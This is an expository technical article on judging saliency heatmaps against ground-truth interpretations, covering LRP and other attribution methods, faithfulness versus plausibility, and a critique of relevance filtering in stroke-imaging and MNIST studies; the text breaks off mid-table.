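# Validating Saliency Explanations Against Known Ground-Truth Interpretations

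## What a saliency heatmap shows and what would make it correct

A saliency heatmap is a picture that shows which parts of an input drove a neural network's prediction. If a network labels a photograph "boat", the heatmap holds a number for each pixel and high numbers appear in red, so a viewer can see whether the hull or the surrounding water mattered more. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) recommends checks of this kind because a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting accidental patterns in its data. But heatmaps are often noisy, and cleaning one up requires some idea of what the clean version should look like.

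A saliency heatmap is computed from the network's output score. A classifier takes in an image as a list of values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the activations (outputs) of the layer below by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The top layer has one unit per class, and its value is the score for that class. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "boat" can rise merely because the scores for other classes fall. Below, $f(x)$ stands for the score of the class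 in question. An attribution method is any procedure that takes the trained network and one input and returns a heatmap with an entry $R_i$ for each feature $x_i$.

### Five ways to compute one

The gradient method starts from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. Simonyan and colleagues therefore defined the heatmap as

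$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

and for colour images they took the largest value among a pixel's three channels. A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. Montavon and colleagues point out that this answers the question of what would make an image more or less a car, which differs from the question of what makes it a car.

Multiplying the gradient by the input comes closer to answering the second question. The product $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$ is nonzero only if feature $i$ is present in the input and the score responds to it. For ReLU networks without biases, these products sum exactly to $f(x)$.

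Both methods look at the slope in one place, and the slope there can be zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire score. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For images this is commonly a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

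$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is ½, and $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the function's whole rise. In general, the entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Attributions depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. The two results describe the same prediction relative to different baselines.

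Class activation maps start near the top of the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, and grid $k$ records, as $A_k(u,v)$, how strongly some visual pattern is present at position $(u,v)$. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used, the class score is a weighted sum of the grid totals, with weight $w_k^c$ for grid $k$ and class $c$. Doing the same sum position by position gives the map

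$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(u,v),$$

whose entries again total the class score. The grids in these networks measured about 14 by 14, so the map has to be stretched to the size of the image, and it comes out as soft blobs.

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. The simplest version, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers portions of the image and records what happens to the classifier's output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this more systematically. It cuts the image into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels), makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, by minimising

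$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

Here $z$ is the altered image, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that is larger for altered images closer to the original. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the score of patch $i$. Limiting the number of patches with nonzero coefficients keeps the result readable.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed to take the score itself and hand it back down through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has arrived at the pixels. The share that lands on a unit or pixel is its relevance. They defined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by constraints and not by a single formula: each unit distributes all its relevance among its inputs, and each unit's own relevance is the sum of what it receives from above.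 Many rules satisfy this. A common one is

$$p_{ij} = a_i\, w^+_{ij}, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_j \cdot \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_k p_{kj}} .$$

The index $i$ denotes a unit in the lower layer and $j$ a unit in the layer above it. $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to unit $j$, and the rule computes $R_i$. Unit $i$ has activation $a_i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $j$. The plus sign means that negative weights count as zero, so $p_{ij}$ is the positive contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. The index $k$ runs over all the lower-layer units, including $i$, so the fraction is unit $i$'s share of the total positive input to unit $j$. If that total is zero, so is the denominator, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

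In a small example, one layer has two inputs, with activations $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, two outputs, and no biases. The weights into the first output are 1 and 1, and those into the second are 2 and −0.5. The first output is then $1 + 2 = 3$ and the second is $2 - 1 = 1$. The network's score is their sum, 4, so the outputs have relevance 3 and 1.

The first output received positive contributions of 1 and 2, and it passes down a third of its relevance to the first input and two thirds to the second. The second output received a positive contribution only from the first input, which gets all of its relevance:

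$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{2}{2}\cdot 1 = 2, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{0}{2}\cdot 1 = 2.$$

The total was 4 above the layer and is 4 below it. This holds for any numbers, as long as no denominator is zero, because the shares that unit $j$ hands out always add up to one:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{\sum_i a_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w^+_{kj}} = \sum_j R_j .$$

Repeating the step down to the input gives pixel relevances that add up to $f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation property to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a node must flow out of it. With ReLU activations and a positive score, the rule also never produces negative relevance. Other LRP rules do, and their negative values mean evidence against the class. The computation produces a complete set of relevance values at every layer, so one can alter them before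 passing them further down.

Conservation still leaves a great deal open. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that a method which spreads the score evenly over all pixels conserves it perfectly, and so does one which gives everything to the first pixel. Less silly methods disagree too. Here is what the ones above produce for the same small network:

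| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.5 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Hiding one input at a time (setting it to 0) | 2 | 1 |
| LIME, all four visible/hidden combinations, equal weights (rounded) | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| LRP, rule above | 2 | 2 |

Class activation maps are missing because the toy network has no grid of positions. The gradient rows follow from the score near this input, which equals $3a_1 + 0.5a_2$. The next two rows come from hiding inputs. The score is 2 with the first input hidden, 3 with the second hidden, and 0 with both hidden. Depending on the method, the first input matters either six times as much as the second or equally. No row contains an arithmetic error, so picking the correct one requires a standard from outside the methods.

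### Three things called ground truth

The standard researchers usually have in mind is a ground-truth interpretation, meaning a correct account of which input features mattered, regardless of the attribution method used. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Generalization on the Enhancement of Layerwise Relevance Interpretability of Deep Neural Network*, build a theory of heatmap errors on the explicit assumption that such an account exists. Testing a heatmap requires a concrete reference map to compare it with, and these maps come from at least three different sources.

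*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which they differ. A network is trained to tell X-ray images with a tumour from images without one. By accident, all the tumour images also contain a small cross at the bottom, and the network learns to classify by the cross.

One possible ground truth is the rule that produced the data. In this collection, an image is labelled "tumour" when the patient has a tumour, and every image with that label also contains a cross. A map of everything associated with the label would cover both the diseased tissue and the cross. This ground truth depends only on the dataset, not on any trained network.

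This trained network relies on the cross. The tumour score drops sharply when the cross is covered and rises when the cross is pasted into a healthy patient's image. Each of these changes is an intervention, a controlled change to one part of the input made to measure the change in the output. The map for this network contains only the cross. A second network trained on the same images might have learned to use the tissue instead, and its map would then differ from the first network's.

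Finally, there is the region a person would mark. A radiologist asked to outline the evidence would draw around the tumour. Most radiologists would not think to mark the cross, and if they did think of it, they would deliberately leave it out.

The same image therefore has three reference maps: tissue and cross, cross alone, and tissue alone. It is easy to switch between them without noticing. Zhou and colleagues show a class activation map for a photograph of someone cutting trees, with the chainsaw highlighted. Tjoa and Guan suggest that this heatmap might be reconsidered, perhaps with more weight on the whole tree. That is reasonable as a view about what belongs to cutting a tree, but a person's sense of the scene cannot establish whether the network used the tree.

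The three maps can also be similar. If the tumour images had carried no cross and only the tissue had distinguished the two classes, an accurate network would almost certainly have used the tissue, and the radiologist would have marked the same place. Researchers disagree about whether the three can be reconciled in general.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes "faithfulness", how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from "plausibility", how convincing it is to people. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computed, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect to see. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) calls faithfulness "fidelity".

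In the X-ray case, a heatmap that highlights the cross is faithful even though it looks wrong, and the plausible heatmap, which highlights the tumour, is unfaithful. Faithfulness is therefore agreement with the second of the three reference maps, and plausibility is agreement with the third. The rule behind the data matters for faithfulness only to the extent that the network learned it.

An explanation can be plausible because it was designed to be. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, produces a text to accompany the model's decision. The text may read well, but nothing guarantees that it has any connection to how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,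 together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes, so it will deviate from that process for some inputs. They find it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure, though, because nobody can directly observe a network's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers must instead rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

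## Filtering relevance by amplitude in a stroke-imaging network

In *Enhancing the Extraction of Interpretable Information for Ischemic Stroke Imaging*, Tjoa, Guo and colleagues (2019) studied a network that outlines stroke damage in brain scans. They filtered the LRP relevance values as these passed back through the network, instead of cleaning the finished heatmap. Suppressing the largest values at every layer produced heatmaps that covered much more of the brain, but there is little evidence that this made them more faithful.

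### The networks and their raw heatmaps

The scans came from ISLES 2017, a public competition on ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery starves part of the brain of blood. Winzeck, Hakim and colleagues (2018), in *ISLES 2016 and 2017*, describe the data. The organisers released 43 patients for training and kept 32 for testing. The input for each patient is a set of MRI images from before treatment. The lesion outline, however, comes from a scan 90 days later, on which a neuroradiologist marked the final damage by hand. A network trained on these data has to forecast which tissue will be lost, and much of what decides this is not in the early images. The best average Dice score on the test patients was 0.32. (Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and the hand-drawn lesion, and 1 is a perfect match.)

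Tjoa and colleagues used MRI scans from the 43 training patients in six modalities, or kinds of image. ADC maps how freely water diffuses through the tissue, and the other five (MTT, rCBF, rCBV, Tmax and TTP) describe the volume, flow and timing of the blood supply. Their network was a 3D U-Net, which shrinks the scan in stages, enlarges it again, and copies detail from the early layers to the late ones. It scores every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) rather than producing a single score per class. They trained separate networks on slices of 48 by 48, 96 by 96, 144 by 144 and 192 by 192 pixels.

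LRP was first developed for classifiers, so Tjoa and colleagues adapted it for a U-Net. They used the whole predicted lesion volume as the starting relevance. Where the U-Net joins an early stack of feature maps to a late one, they split the relevance into two stacks of matching shape and passed each back along the corresponding path. This produced one three-dimensional heatmap per modality.

The raw heatmaps looked wrong in two ways. For patient 27, in a network that used full-size images, nearly all the relevance was in one small spot, although the network had outlined the lesion well (Dice 0.755). For patient 4, in a network that used the smallest images (Dice 0.769), a large part of the brain had negative relevance, as if that tissue were evidence against the lesion the network had found.

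The map for patient 27 was arguably at least incomplete, because the lesions in the ISLES test set average 38 millilitres, and drawing the edge of a lesion that size requires information from many places. This is a reason to distrust the raw map, but it doesn't show what the right one looks like.

### Pass filters and clamp filters

Tjoa and colleagues used two amplitude filters, and both judge a relevance value by its size relative to the largest one around. Let $R_i$ be the relevance at position $i$ of a layer and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute value in that layer. The first step is to divide, $r_i = R_i / R_{\max}$, which puts every value between −1 and 1. The second step applies one of these rules, with a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

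$$P_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r| \le \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad C_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r| \le \alpha \\ \alpha & \text{if } r > \alpha \\ -\alpha & \text{if } r < -\alpha \end{cases}$$

The pass filter $P_\alpha$ deletes relevance values above the threshold, while the clamp filter $C_\alpha$ reduces those values to the threshold and keeps their sign. Multiplying by $R_{\max}$ then restores the original scale. LRP distributes the filtered values to the next layer down, where the procedure repeats with that layer's maximum.

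Here is what both filters do to a row of six relevance values with $\alpha = 0.2$:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance in the layer | 2 | −1 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Divided by 50 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| After the pass filter | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Pass filter, rescaled | 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| After the clamp filter | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
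| Clamp filter, rescaled | 2 | −1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The fourth position holds a spike, which makes it the most relevant before filtering. The pass filter sets its relevance to zero. The clamp leaves it tied with the sixth position for the highest relevance, which removes the difference between 50 and 20.

The threshold is relative, so the filters act even when a layer contains no spike. Dividing by the largest value always turns that value into 1, which is above $\alpha$. For example, the row 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 has no outlier, and its normalised values are 1 and 0.8. A 0.2-pass filter removes them all because they exceed 0.2. A 0.2-clamp turns them into six equal values of 1, which at least keeps every position on the map.

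Tjoa and colleagues also ran the pass filter with a lower limit, so that it kept only values between $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. This removed the small values so they could see the large ones alone.

### What the filters did

For patient 4, a 0.4-pass filter and a 0.2-clamp both produced a map in which the brain slice contributed to the lesion prediction. For patient 27, a 0.05-pass filter failed to bring out a usable pattern. A 0.05-clamp spread the relevance over the entire brain slice but left artefacts outside the brain. A 0.1-clamp kept the relevance inside the brain but lost some brain regions.

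To put a number on the improvement, they defined an inclusivity coefficient for two regions $a$ and $b$:

$$D(a,b) = \frac{|a \cap b|}{|b|}$$

The bars count voxels, so $D$ is the share of region $b$ that region $a$ covers. Region $a$ is always the heatmap. The result is called "ground-truth inclusivity" when $b$ is the hand-drawn lesion and "input-inclusivity" when $b$ is the bright part of the input image. The ISLES organisers had already removed the skull from the images, so the bright part is roughly the brain, and input-inclusivity is roughly the share of the brain that the heatmap covers.

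Tjoa and colleagues plotted input-inclusivity for patients 4 and 27. In the networks with the smallest images, the mean rose from 0.0079 (under 1% of the brain) without a filter to 0.2587 (about a quarter) with a 0.2-pass filter. A figure caption gives 0.4646 for patient 4 with the same filter and image size, so the size of the gain is unclear, but both values show an increase. For patient 27 and the 96-by-96 networks, input-inclusivity reached 0.2599 with the same filter. Clamp filters brought larger improvements at every threshold the team tried.

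Removing the small values had the opposite effect. Even with a lower limit of only 0.05, input-inclusivity fell to almost zero. The heatmaps still contained some relevance, such as the isolated spikes that remained for patient 4 when only values between 0.1 and 1 were kept.

They concluded that the large relevance values were noise and that the small ones held the useful information. They suggested that large values reinforce each other from layer to layer until a few positions obscure the rest. Filtering at each layer would then stop this build-up early and preserve the weaker pattern. They presented this as a supposition and did not trace individual large values through the network to their origin.

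The spikes may also come from the arithmetic of LRP. The rule from the previous section ignores negative weights, but Bach and colleagues also give a version that keeps them, with shares $a_i w_{ij} / \sum_k a_k w_{kj}$. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9. They add up to 0.1, so the shares are 100 and −99. These still sum to 1, but a unit of no special importance has produced two enormous values. Tjoa and colleagues give the formula without negative weights, but the pseudocode in their annex has no step that drops them. It divides by the layer's ordinary output plus $10^{-9}$, a constant too small to prevent such large values. If their networks ran that version, some of the spikes may be artifacts of the division. That would support their view that spikes are noise, but it would also suggest a different remedy, which is to change the rule that creates them.

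They also proposed that the threshold $\alpha$ has a "sweet spot", low enough to suppress the noise and high enough to keep the information. To find it, they averaged each normalised heatmap and looked at how widely the averages varied. For the smallest images, the variation grew as they lowered $\alpha$ and then shrank at 0.05, which they took as a sign that the filter had begun to remove information. They rightly called this link between variation and information an informal hypothesis, since the averages of meaningless maps can vary too.

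The researchers also describe their goal more abstractly. A perfectly trained network would have a "true explanation", and a badly trained one has a distorted version of it. The goal is to choose a filter for each layer that brings the distorted version as close as possible to the true one. Nobody had the true explanation for stroke scans, so they could not measure how close any filter came.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

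The inclusivity coefficient is a recall measure, so it counts how much of the target a heatmap covers and ignores whatever else the heatmap covers. Tjoa and colleagues chose this because tissue outside the lesion may well help to predict the lesion's position and size, and they did not want to penalise a heatmap for including it. As a result, a heatmap that marks every voxel in the scan scores a perfect 1 on both versions of the coefficient. A heatmap that marks a random 26% of the voxels scores about 0.26 on average, which is what the 0.2-pass filter scored. To tell these cases apart, one also needs to know how much the heatmap covers in total, which a precision score takes into account.

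Another problem with input-inclusivity is that it measures coverage of the whole brain, not the lesion. If a brain fills 1,000 voxels and the lesion fills 30 of them, a heatmap that marks exactly the lesion scores 0.03, while one that marks the whole brain scores 1. The brain outline is also not one of the three reference maps from the previous section. Input-inclusivity can at most show that relevance is not confined to a few odd voxels.

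The lesion outline would have been a better target for plausibility, but it is a flawed one for faithfulness, as a later experiment on a different disease illustrates. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024), Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues cut lesions out of their surroundings and placed them on a black background. Their network no longer detected the lesions, because it needed about 7 millimetres of surrounding tissue to do so. A faithful heatmap for that network has to extend past the lesion's edge, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it should fill the brain.

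The result with the small values is weaker than it seems. A lower limit of 0.05 removes every voxel whose value is below 5% of the maximum, not the smallest 5% of voxels. In a layer with a strong spike, this can be nearly all of them. For example, if the spike is 1,000 and everything else is below 50, only the spike remains. A score that counts voxels must then collapse, whether or not the small values are random. The experiment shows that the relevance is very uneven, but it cannot show which part of it is informative.

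The clamp's advantage would also be expected whatever the network had learned. A pass filter sets positions to zero, which a clamp never does, so the clamped map should cover more of the brain.

For Patient 4, much of the brain counts against the lesion in the raw map but in favour of it in the filtered map. The filter has therefore changed the content of the explanation, not just its legibility, and the two maps cannot both be right about the network. Tjoa and colleagues did not report an intervention that could help decide between them, such as replacing some of that tissue with neutral values and running the network again to see whether the lesion score rises or falls.

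The authors also chose thresholds partly by looking at whether the relevance filled the brain and stayed inside it. The values that worked differed between the two patients (0.4 or 0.2 for the small images, 0.05 or 0.1 for the large ones). When the 0.1-clamp left out some regions, they wrote that this might be correct, since distant tissue may matter less, and that only better medical knowledge could settle it. Tjoa and Guan repeated in 2020 that the inclusivity score included no medical constraint. Choosing a threshold because the heatmap covers the brain will improve a score that measures how much of the brain the heatmap covers.

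Tjoa and colleagues showed results only for patients whose lesions the network had predicted well. They disclosed this and argued that a good heatmap for a bad prediction would be meaningless. That holds if heatmaps are judged on plausibility, but a faithful heatmap of a failed prediction would be among the most useful, because it could show what misled the network. Without the failures, such as patients 2 and 45, who had small scattered lesions, readers also cannot tell whether the filters produce the same brain-shaped map regardless of what the network did.

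The good scores also do not guarantee that the networks had learned something general, because patients 4 and 27 were part of the training data. The best network's average Dice on those data was 0.554, far above the 0.32 that the best ISLES team achieved on unseen patients. Tjoa and colleagues stopped training after 80 passes through the data to limit overfitting, but acknowledged that the risk remained with so few patients. A heatmap can still be faithful to a network that has partly memorised its patients, but it will probably look strange.

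The filters also break LRP's conservation property. In the table above, the total falls from 80 to 10 or 30 in a single step. If ten consecutive layers each lost relevance in the same proportion as the clamp example, less than a ten-thousandth of it would reach the input. Something like this seems to have happened to patient 27, whose largest relevance value after the 0.05-clamp was 0.00014. For patient 4, however, the 0.4-pass filter raised the largest value from about 1,242 to 1,844, possibly because it had deleted negative values that would otherwise have cancelled positive ones further down.

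After such changes, a relevance value is no longer a share of the score. Tjoa and colleagues divided each heatmap by its own maximum before displaying it, which left only the pattern. Because they did this separately for each modality, readers cannot tell from the maps whether the network relied more on blood flow or on water diffusion. Multiplying the relevance in each layer by a constant would restore the total, but the filter would still have moved relevance from some positions to others without any basis in the network's computation. Losing conservation removes one of the few constraints that tied the filtered maps to the model, though it does not prove them wrong.

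The remaining, narrower finding is that LRP produced very uneven relevance in these U-Nets, and that limiting the large values gave smoother maps that covered more of the brain. Whether spikes are errors in general has to be tested, and Tjoa and Guan found in 2020 that the pattern did not hold in other networks.

### Heatmaps for lesion segmentation since then

Later work has mostly moved away from one heatmap for a whole scan. In the 2026 version of their multiple sclerosis study, Spagnolo and colleagues computed a separate map for each lesion, using data from 687 patients and three networks. Their maps keep the largest gradient at each input position, so that values remain comparable between lesions of different sizes. The peak values differed between correct and false detections, so the high amplitudes carried information in this setting. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) had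 already used such differences in *Exploiting XAI maps to improve MS lesion segmentation and detection in MRI*, where a simple classifier based on features of the maps removed 1,055 of 1,818 false lesions but also 318 of 3,050 real ones.

Evaluation has changed more slowly. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, write that segmentation heatmaps are "almost always judged by visual plausibility", and propose hiding the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the network's confidence drops. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), on skin lesions, still relies on whether the heatmap's peak falls inside the lesion, which it did in 510 of 519 images. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* combines that check with deletion tests on scans from 47 brain-tumour patients. It also compares the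 share of relevance inside the tumour with the share of the image that the tumour occupies, so a map gets no credit for marking the whole image.

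## An error bound for filtering, and a counterexample to the spike hypothesis

The stroke study treated spikes as errors but could not test this assumption. In 2020 Tjoa and Guan calculated how much a filter could improve a heatmap if spikes were errors, then trained four networks on handwritten digits to test whether they were. In most of the four, relevance became spikier as the network improved, so Tjoa and Guan proposed a filter that amplifies spikes instead of suppressing them.

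### Splitting the error in two

The theory deals with one layer at a time. If the activations, weights and incoming relevance are all free of error, LRP returns what Tjoa and Guan call the true relevance, written here as $g$. A poorly trained network has wrong weights and therefore wrong activations, so LRP returns a different value, $g'$. Tjoa and Guan assume that $g$ exists, which is disputed, and give no procedure for finding it.

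This true relevance, like the "true explanation" in the stroke study, belongs to a better network than the one being explained. A heatmap that described the flawed network perfectly would still count as wrong, so reducing the error in this theory does not necessarily make a heatmap more faithful.

They divide the positions of a layer into two groups. At most positions $g'$ is close to $g$, and the difference grows roughly in proportion to the errors in the weights, activations and incoming relevance. At the remaining fraction $p$ of positions, the error is large. The mean absolute error over the layer is then

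$$\text{mean error} = (1-p)\,E[e_{\text{small}}] + p\,E[e_{\text{large}}],$$

where $E$ stands for the average over the group in question.

A filter is supposed to change only the second group. If it replaces $g'$ with $F(g')$, the error at a position in that group is $|g - F(g')|$, which can't exceed $|g| + |F(g')|$. It reaches that limit when the true and filtered values have opposite signs. Averaging gives an upper bound for each treatment, where $M$ is the largest relevance the network can produce.

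As an example, suppose 2% of the positions hold spikes of 5 ($p = 0.02$, $M = 5$), the average size of the true relevance is 0.05, and the clamp limits values to $\alpha = 0.2$:

| Treatment of the spikes | Bound on the large-error term | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $p\,(E\lvert g\rvert + M)$ | 0.02 × 5.05 = 0.101 |
| Clamp at $\alpha$ | $p\,(E\lvert g\rvert + \alpha)$ | 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 |
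| Set to zero | $p\,E\lvert g\rvert$ | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 |

The clamp lowers the bound by a factor of about 20, and zeroing lowers it by a factor of about 100. But these bounds describe the worst case, and the actual errors can rank differently. At a spike where the true relevance is 0.2, the clamp removes the whole error, while zeroing leaves an error of 0.2.

The bounds also don't match the stroke study's filters, because they treat $\alpha$ as an absolute value, while the filters measured it as a fraction of the layer's largest relevance. With spikes of 5, a relative 0.2-clamp limits values to 1, and the bound becomes 0.02 × 1.05 = 0.021. With spikes of 500, it would limit them to 100, so larger spikes raise the threshold meant to contain them. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) similarly avoids dividing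 heatmaps by their maximum because doing so makes the result sensitive to outliers.

### Why a ReLU network has no finite maximum

Some activation functions cap their output, as the sigmoid does between 0 and 1. Tjoa and Guan note that $M$ is then comparable to the ordinary relevance values. ReLU has no upper limit, so no number is large enough to serve as $M$ for every network and input, and the bound is infinite without a filter.

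For LRP, however, Binder and colleagues proved that under the rule that counts only positive contributions, each unit's share of the output score lies between 0 and 1, whatever the weights. If the score is 12, no spike can exceed 12. So $M$ is finite for any single prediction, although a ReLU network's score has no fixed upper limit.

Their guarantee is much weaker for rules that also pass on negative relevance. If a rule multiplies the positive shares by 2 and the negative ones by −1, the proven upper bound after ten layers is about 524,000 times the score, though real values may be far lower. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues, which produced the shares of 100 and −99 in the stroke example, has no upper bound. They also proposed using a larger constant in the denominator and treating positive and negative contributions separately.

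### Choosing the threshold, and filtering every layer

A real spike may have sloping sides, which is why Tjoa and Guan expect an optimum for $\alpha$. Take five neighbouring positions with true relevance 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, where the network produces 0.4, 1, 5, 1 and 0.4. Without a filter, the mean error is 1.28. A clamp at 2 cuts the peak but leaves the two values of 1, whose errors now count among the supposedly small ones, and the mean error is still 0.68. The mean error falls to 0.08 with a clamp at 0.2, but rises to 0.23 with a clamp at 0.05 because the filter also flattens the correct values at the ends. If a spike is isolated and steep, by contrast, moving the threshold barely changes which positions lie above it.

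Finding the best threshold in this example required knowing the true values. The theory gives a reason to expect a "sweet spot" like the one Tjoa and colleagues looked for in the stroke networks, but no way to find it.

The argument also requires the relevance coming from the layer above to be nearly clean, because LRP spreads any error in it. Suppose a false relevance of 5 sits at one position, and the two layers below it are convolutions in which each unit draws on a patch of 3 by 3 positions. The error covers up to 9 positions after the first layer and up to 25 after the second. If the rule conserves relevance and the error covers all 25 positions, it averages 5/25 = 0.2 per position. A clamp at 0.2 would have caught the original spike, but it now lets much of the error through. The $p$ in the formula has grown, and amplitude no longer identifies the bad positions. Filtering each layer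 before computing the next prevents this.

It also propagates any mistake the filter makes. If a filter deletes a correct value near the top of the network, the layers below lose everything that value would have contributed.

### When the spikes are correct

Now suppose the true relevance at those 2% of positions is 5. Leaving the spikes alone causes no error. Clamping them at 0.2 causes a mean error of 0.02 × 4.8 = 0.096, and zeroing them causes a mean error of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, which is a hundred times the bound in the table.

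Setting a position to zero introduces an error exactly as large as the true relevance there, so $p\,E|g|$ is correct as long as the average runs over the positions with spikes. Tjoa and Guan instead averaged over the ordinary positions, assuming that the true relevance is equally large, on average, at both kinds of position. That assumption is reasonable if spikes occur at random, but it fails if they occur where the true relevance is high.

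Some spikes of 5 may be correct while others should have been 0.05. In that case, zeroing all of them reduces the mean error only if more than about half are false. We can't tell from a spike's size whether it is correct.

A clamp does less damage if it affects very few positions. For example, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) caps attributions at the 99.9th percentile before evaluating them, so that outliers do not dominate. Using a percentile fixes the share of affected values, here at one in a thousand. The cap is also applied only once, to the finished map, so its errors don't carry into later layers.

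### Mean power in four digit classifiers

To test whether spikes are errors in general, Tjoa and Guan trained four convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They chose an easy task so that all the networks would reach similarly high accuracy. Two were small, and two resembled AlexNet, a larger image classifier. One network of each type received the digits enlarged to 140 by 140 pixels.

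They measured spikiness with a quantity they call mean power. It compares the average of the relevance values at or above a threshold $t$ with the average of those below it. With $R^+$ as the positive part of a layer's relevance (negative values become zero),

$$MP^+ = \frac{\text{mean of the } R^+_i \text{ with } R^+_i \ge t}{\text{mean of the } R^+_i \text{ with } R^+_i < t}.$$

They compute $MP^-$ in the same way from the sizes of the negative values, and the mean power $MP$ is the average of the two. For the values 1, −1, 2, 12, −4 and 0 with $t = 3$, the positive part is 1, 0, 2, 12, 0, 0. Its upper mean is 12 and its lower mean is 0.6, so $MP^+ = 12/0.6 = 20$. The negative part gives $MP^- = 4/0.2 = 20$, so the mean power is 20. If the spike of 12 doubles, the mean power rises to 30.

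The test assumes that training reduces errors. If errors take the form of spikes, mean power should then fall as a network learns. One network in which it rises would refute the general claim. They measured mean power in the first four convolutional layers every 1,000 training steps, using 240 random test digits each time.

| Network | Parameters | Digits | Mean power during training |
|---|---|---|---|
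| Small network (S1) | 270,578 | original size | generally rises |
| Small network (S2) | 273,381 | enlarged | generally rises |
| AlexNet type (AL1) | 2,664,138 | original size | rises less clearly |
| AlexNet type (AL2) | 2,874,810 | enlarged | falls |

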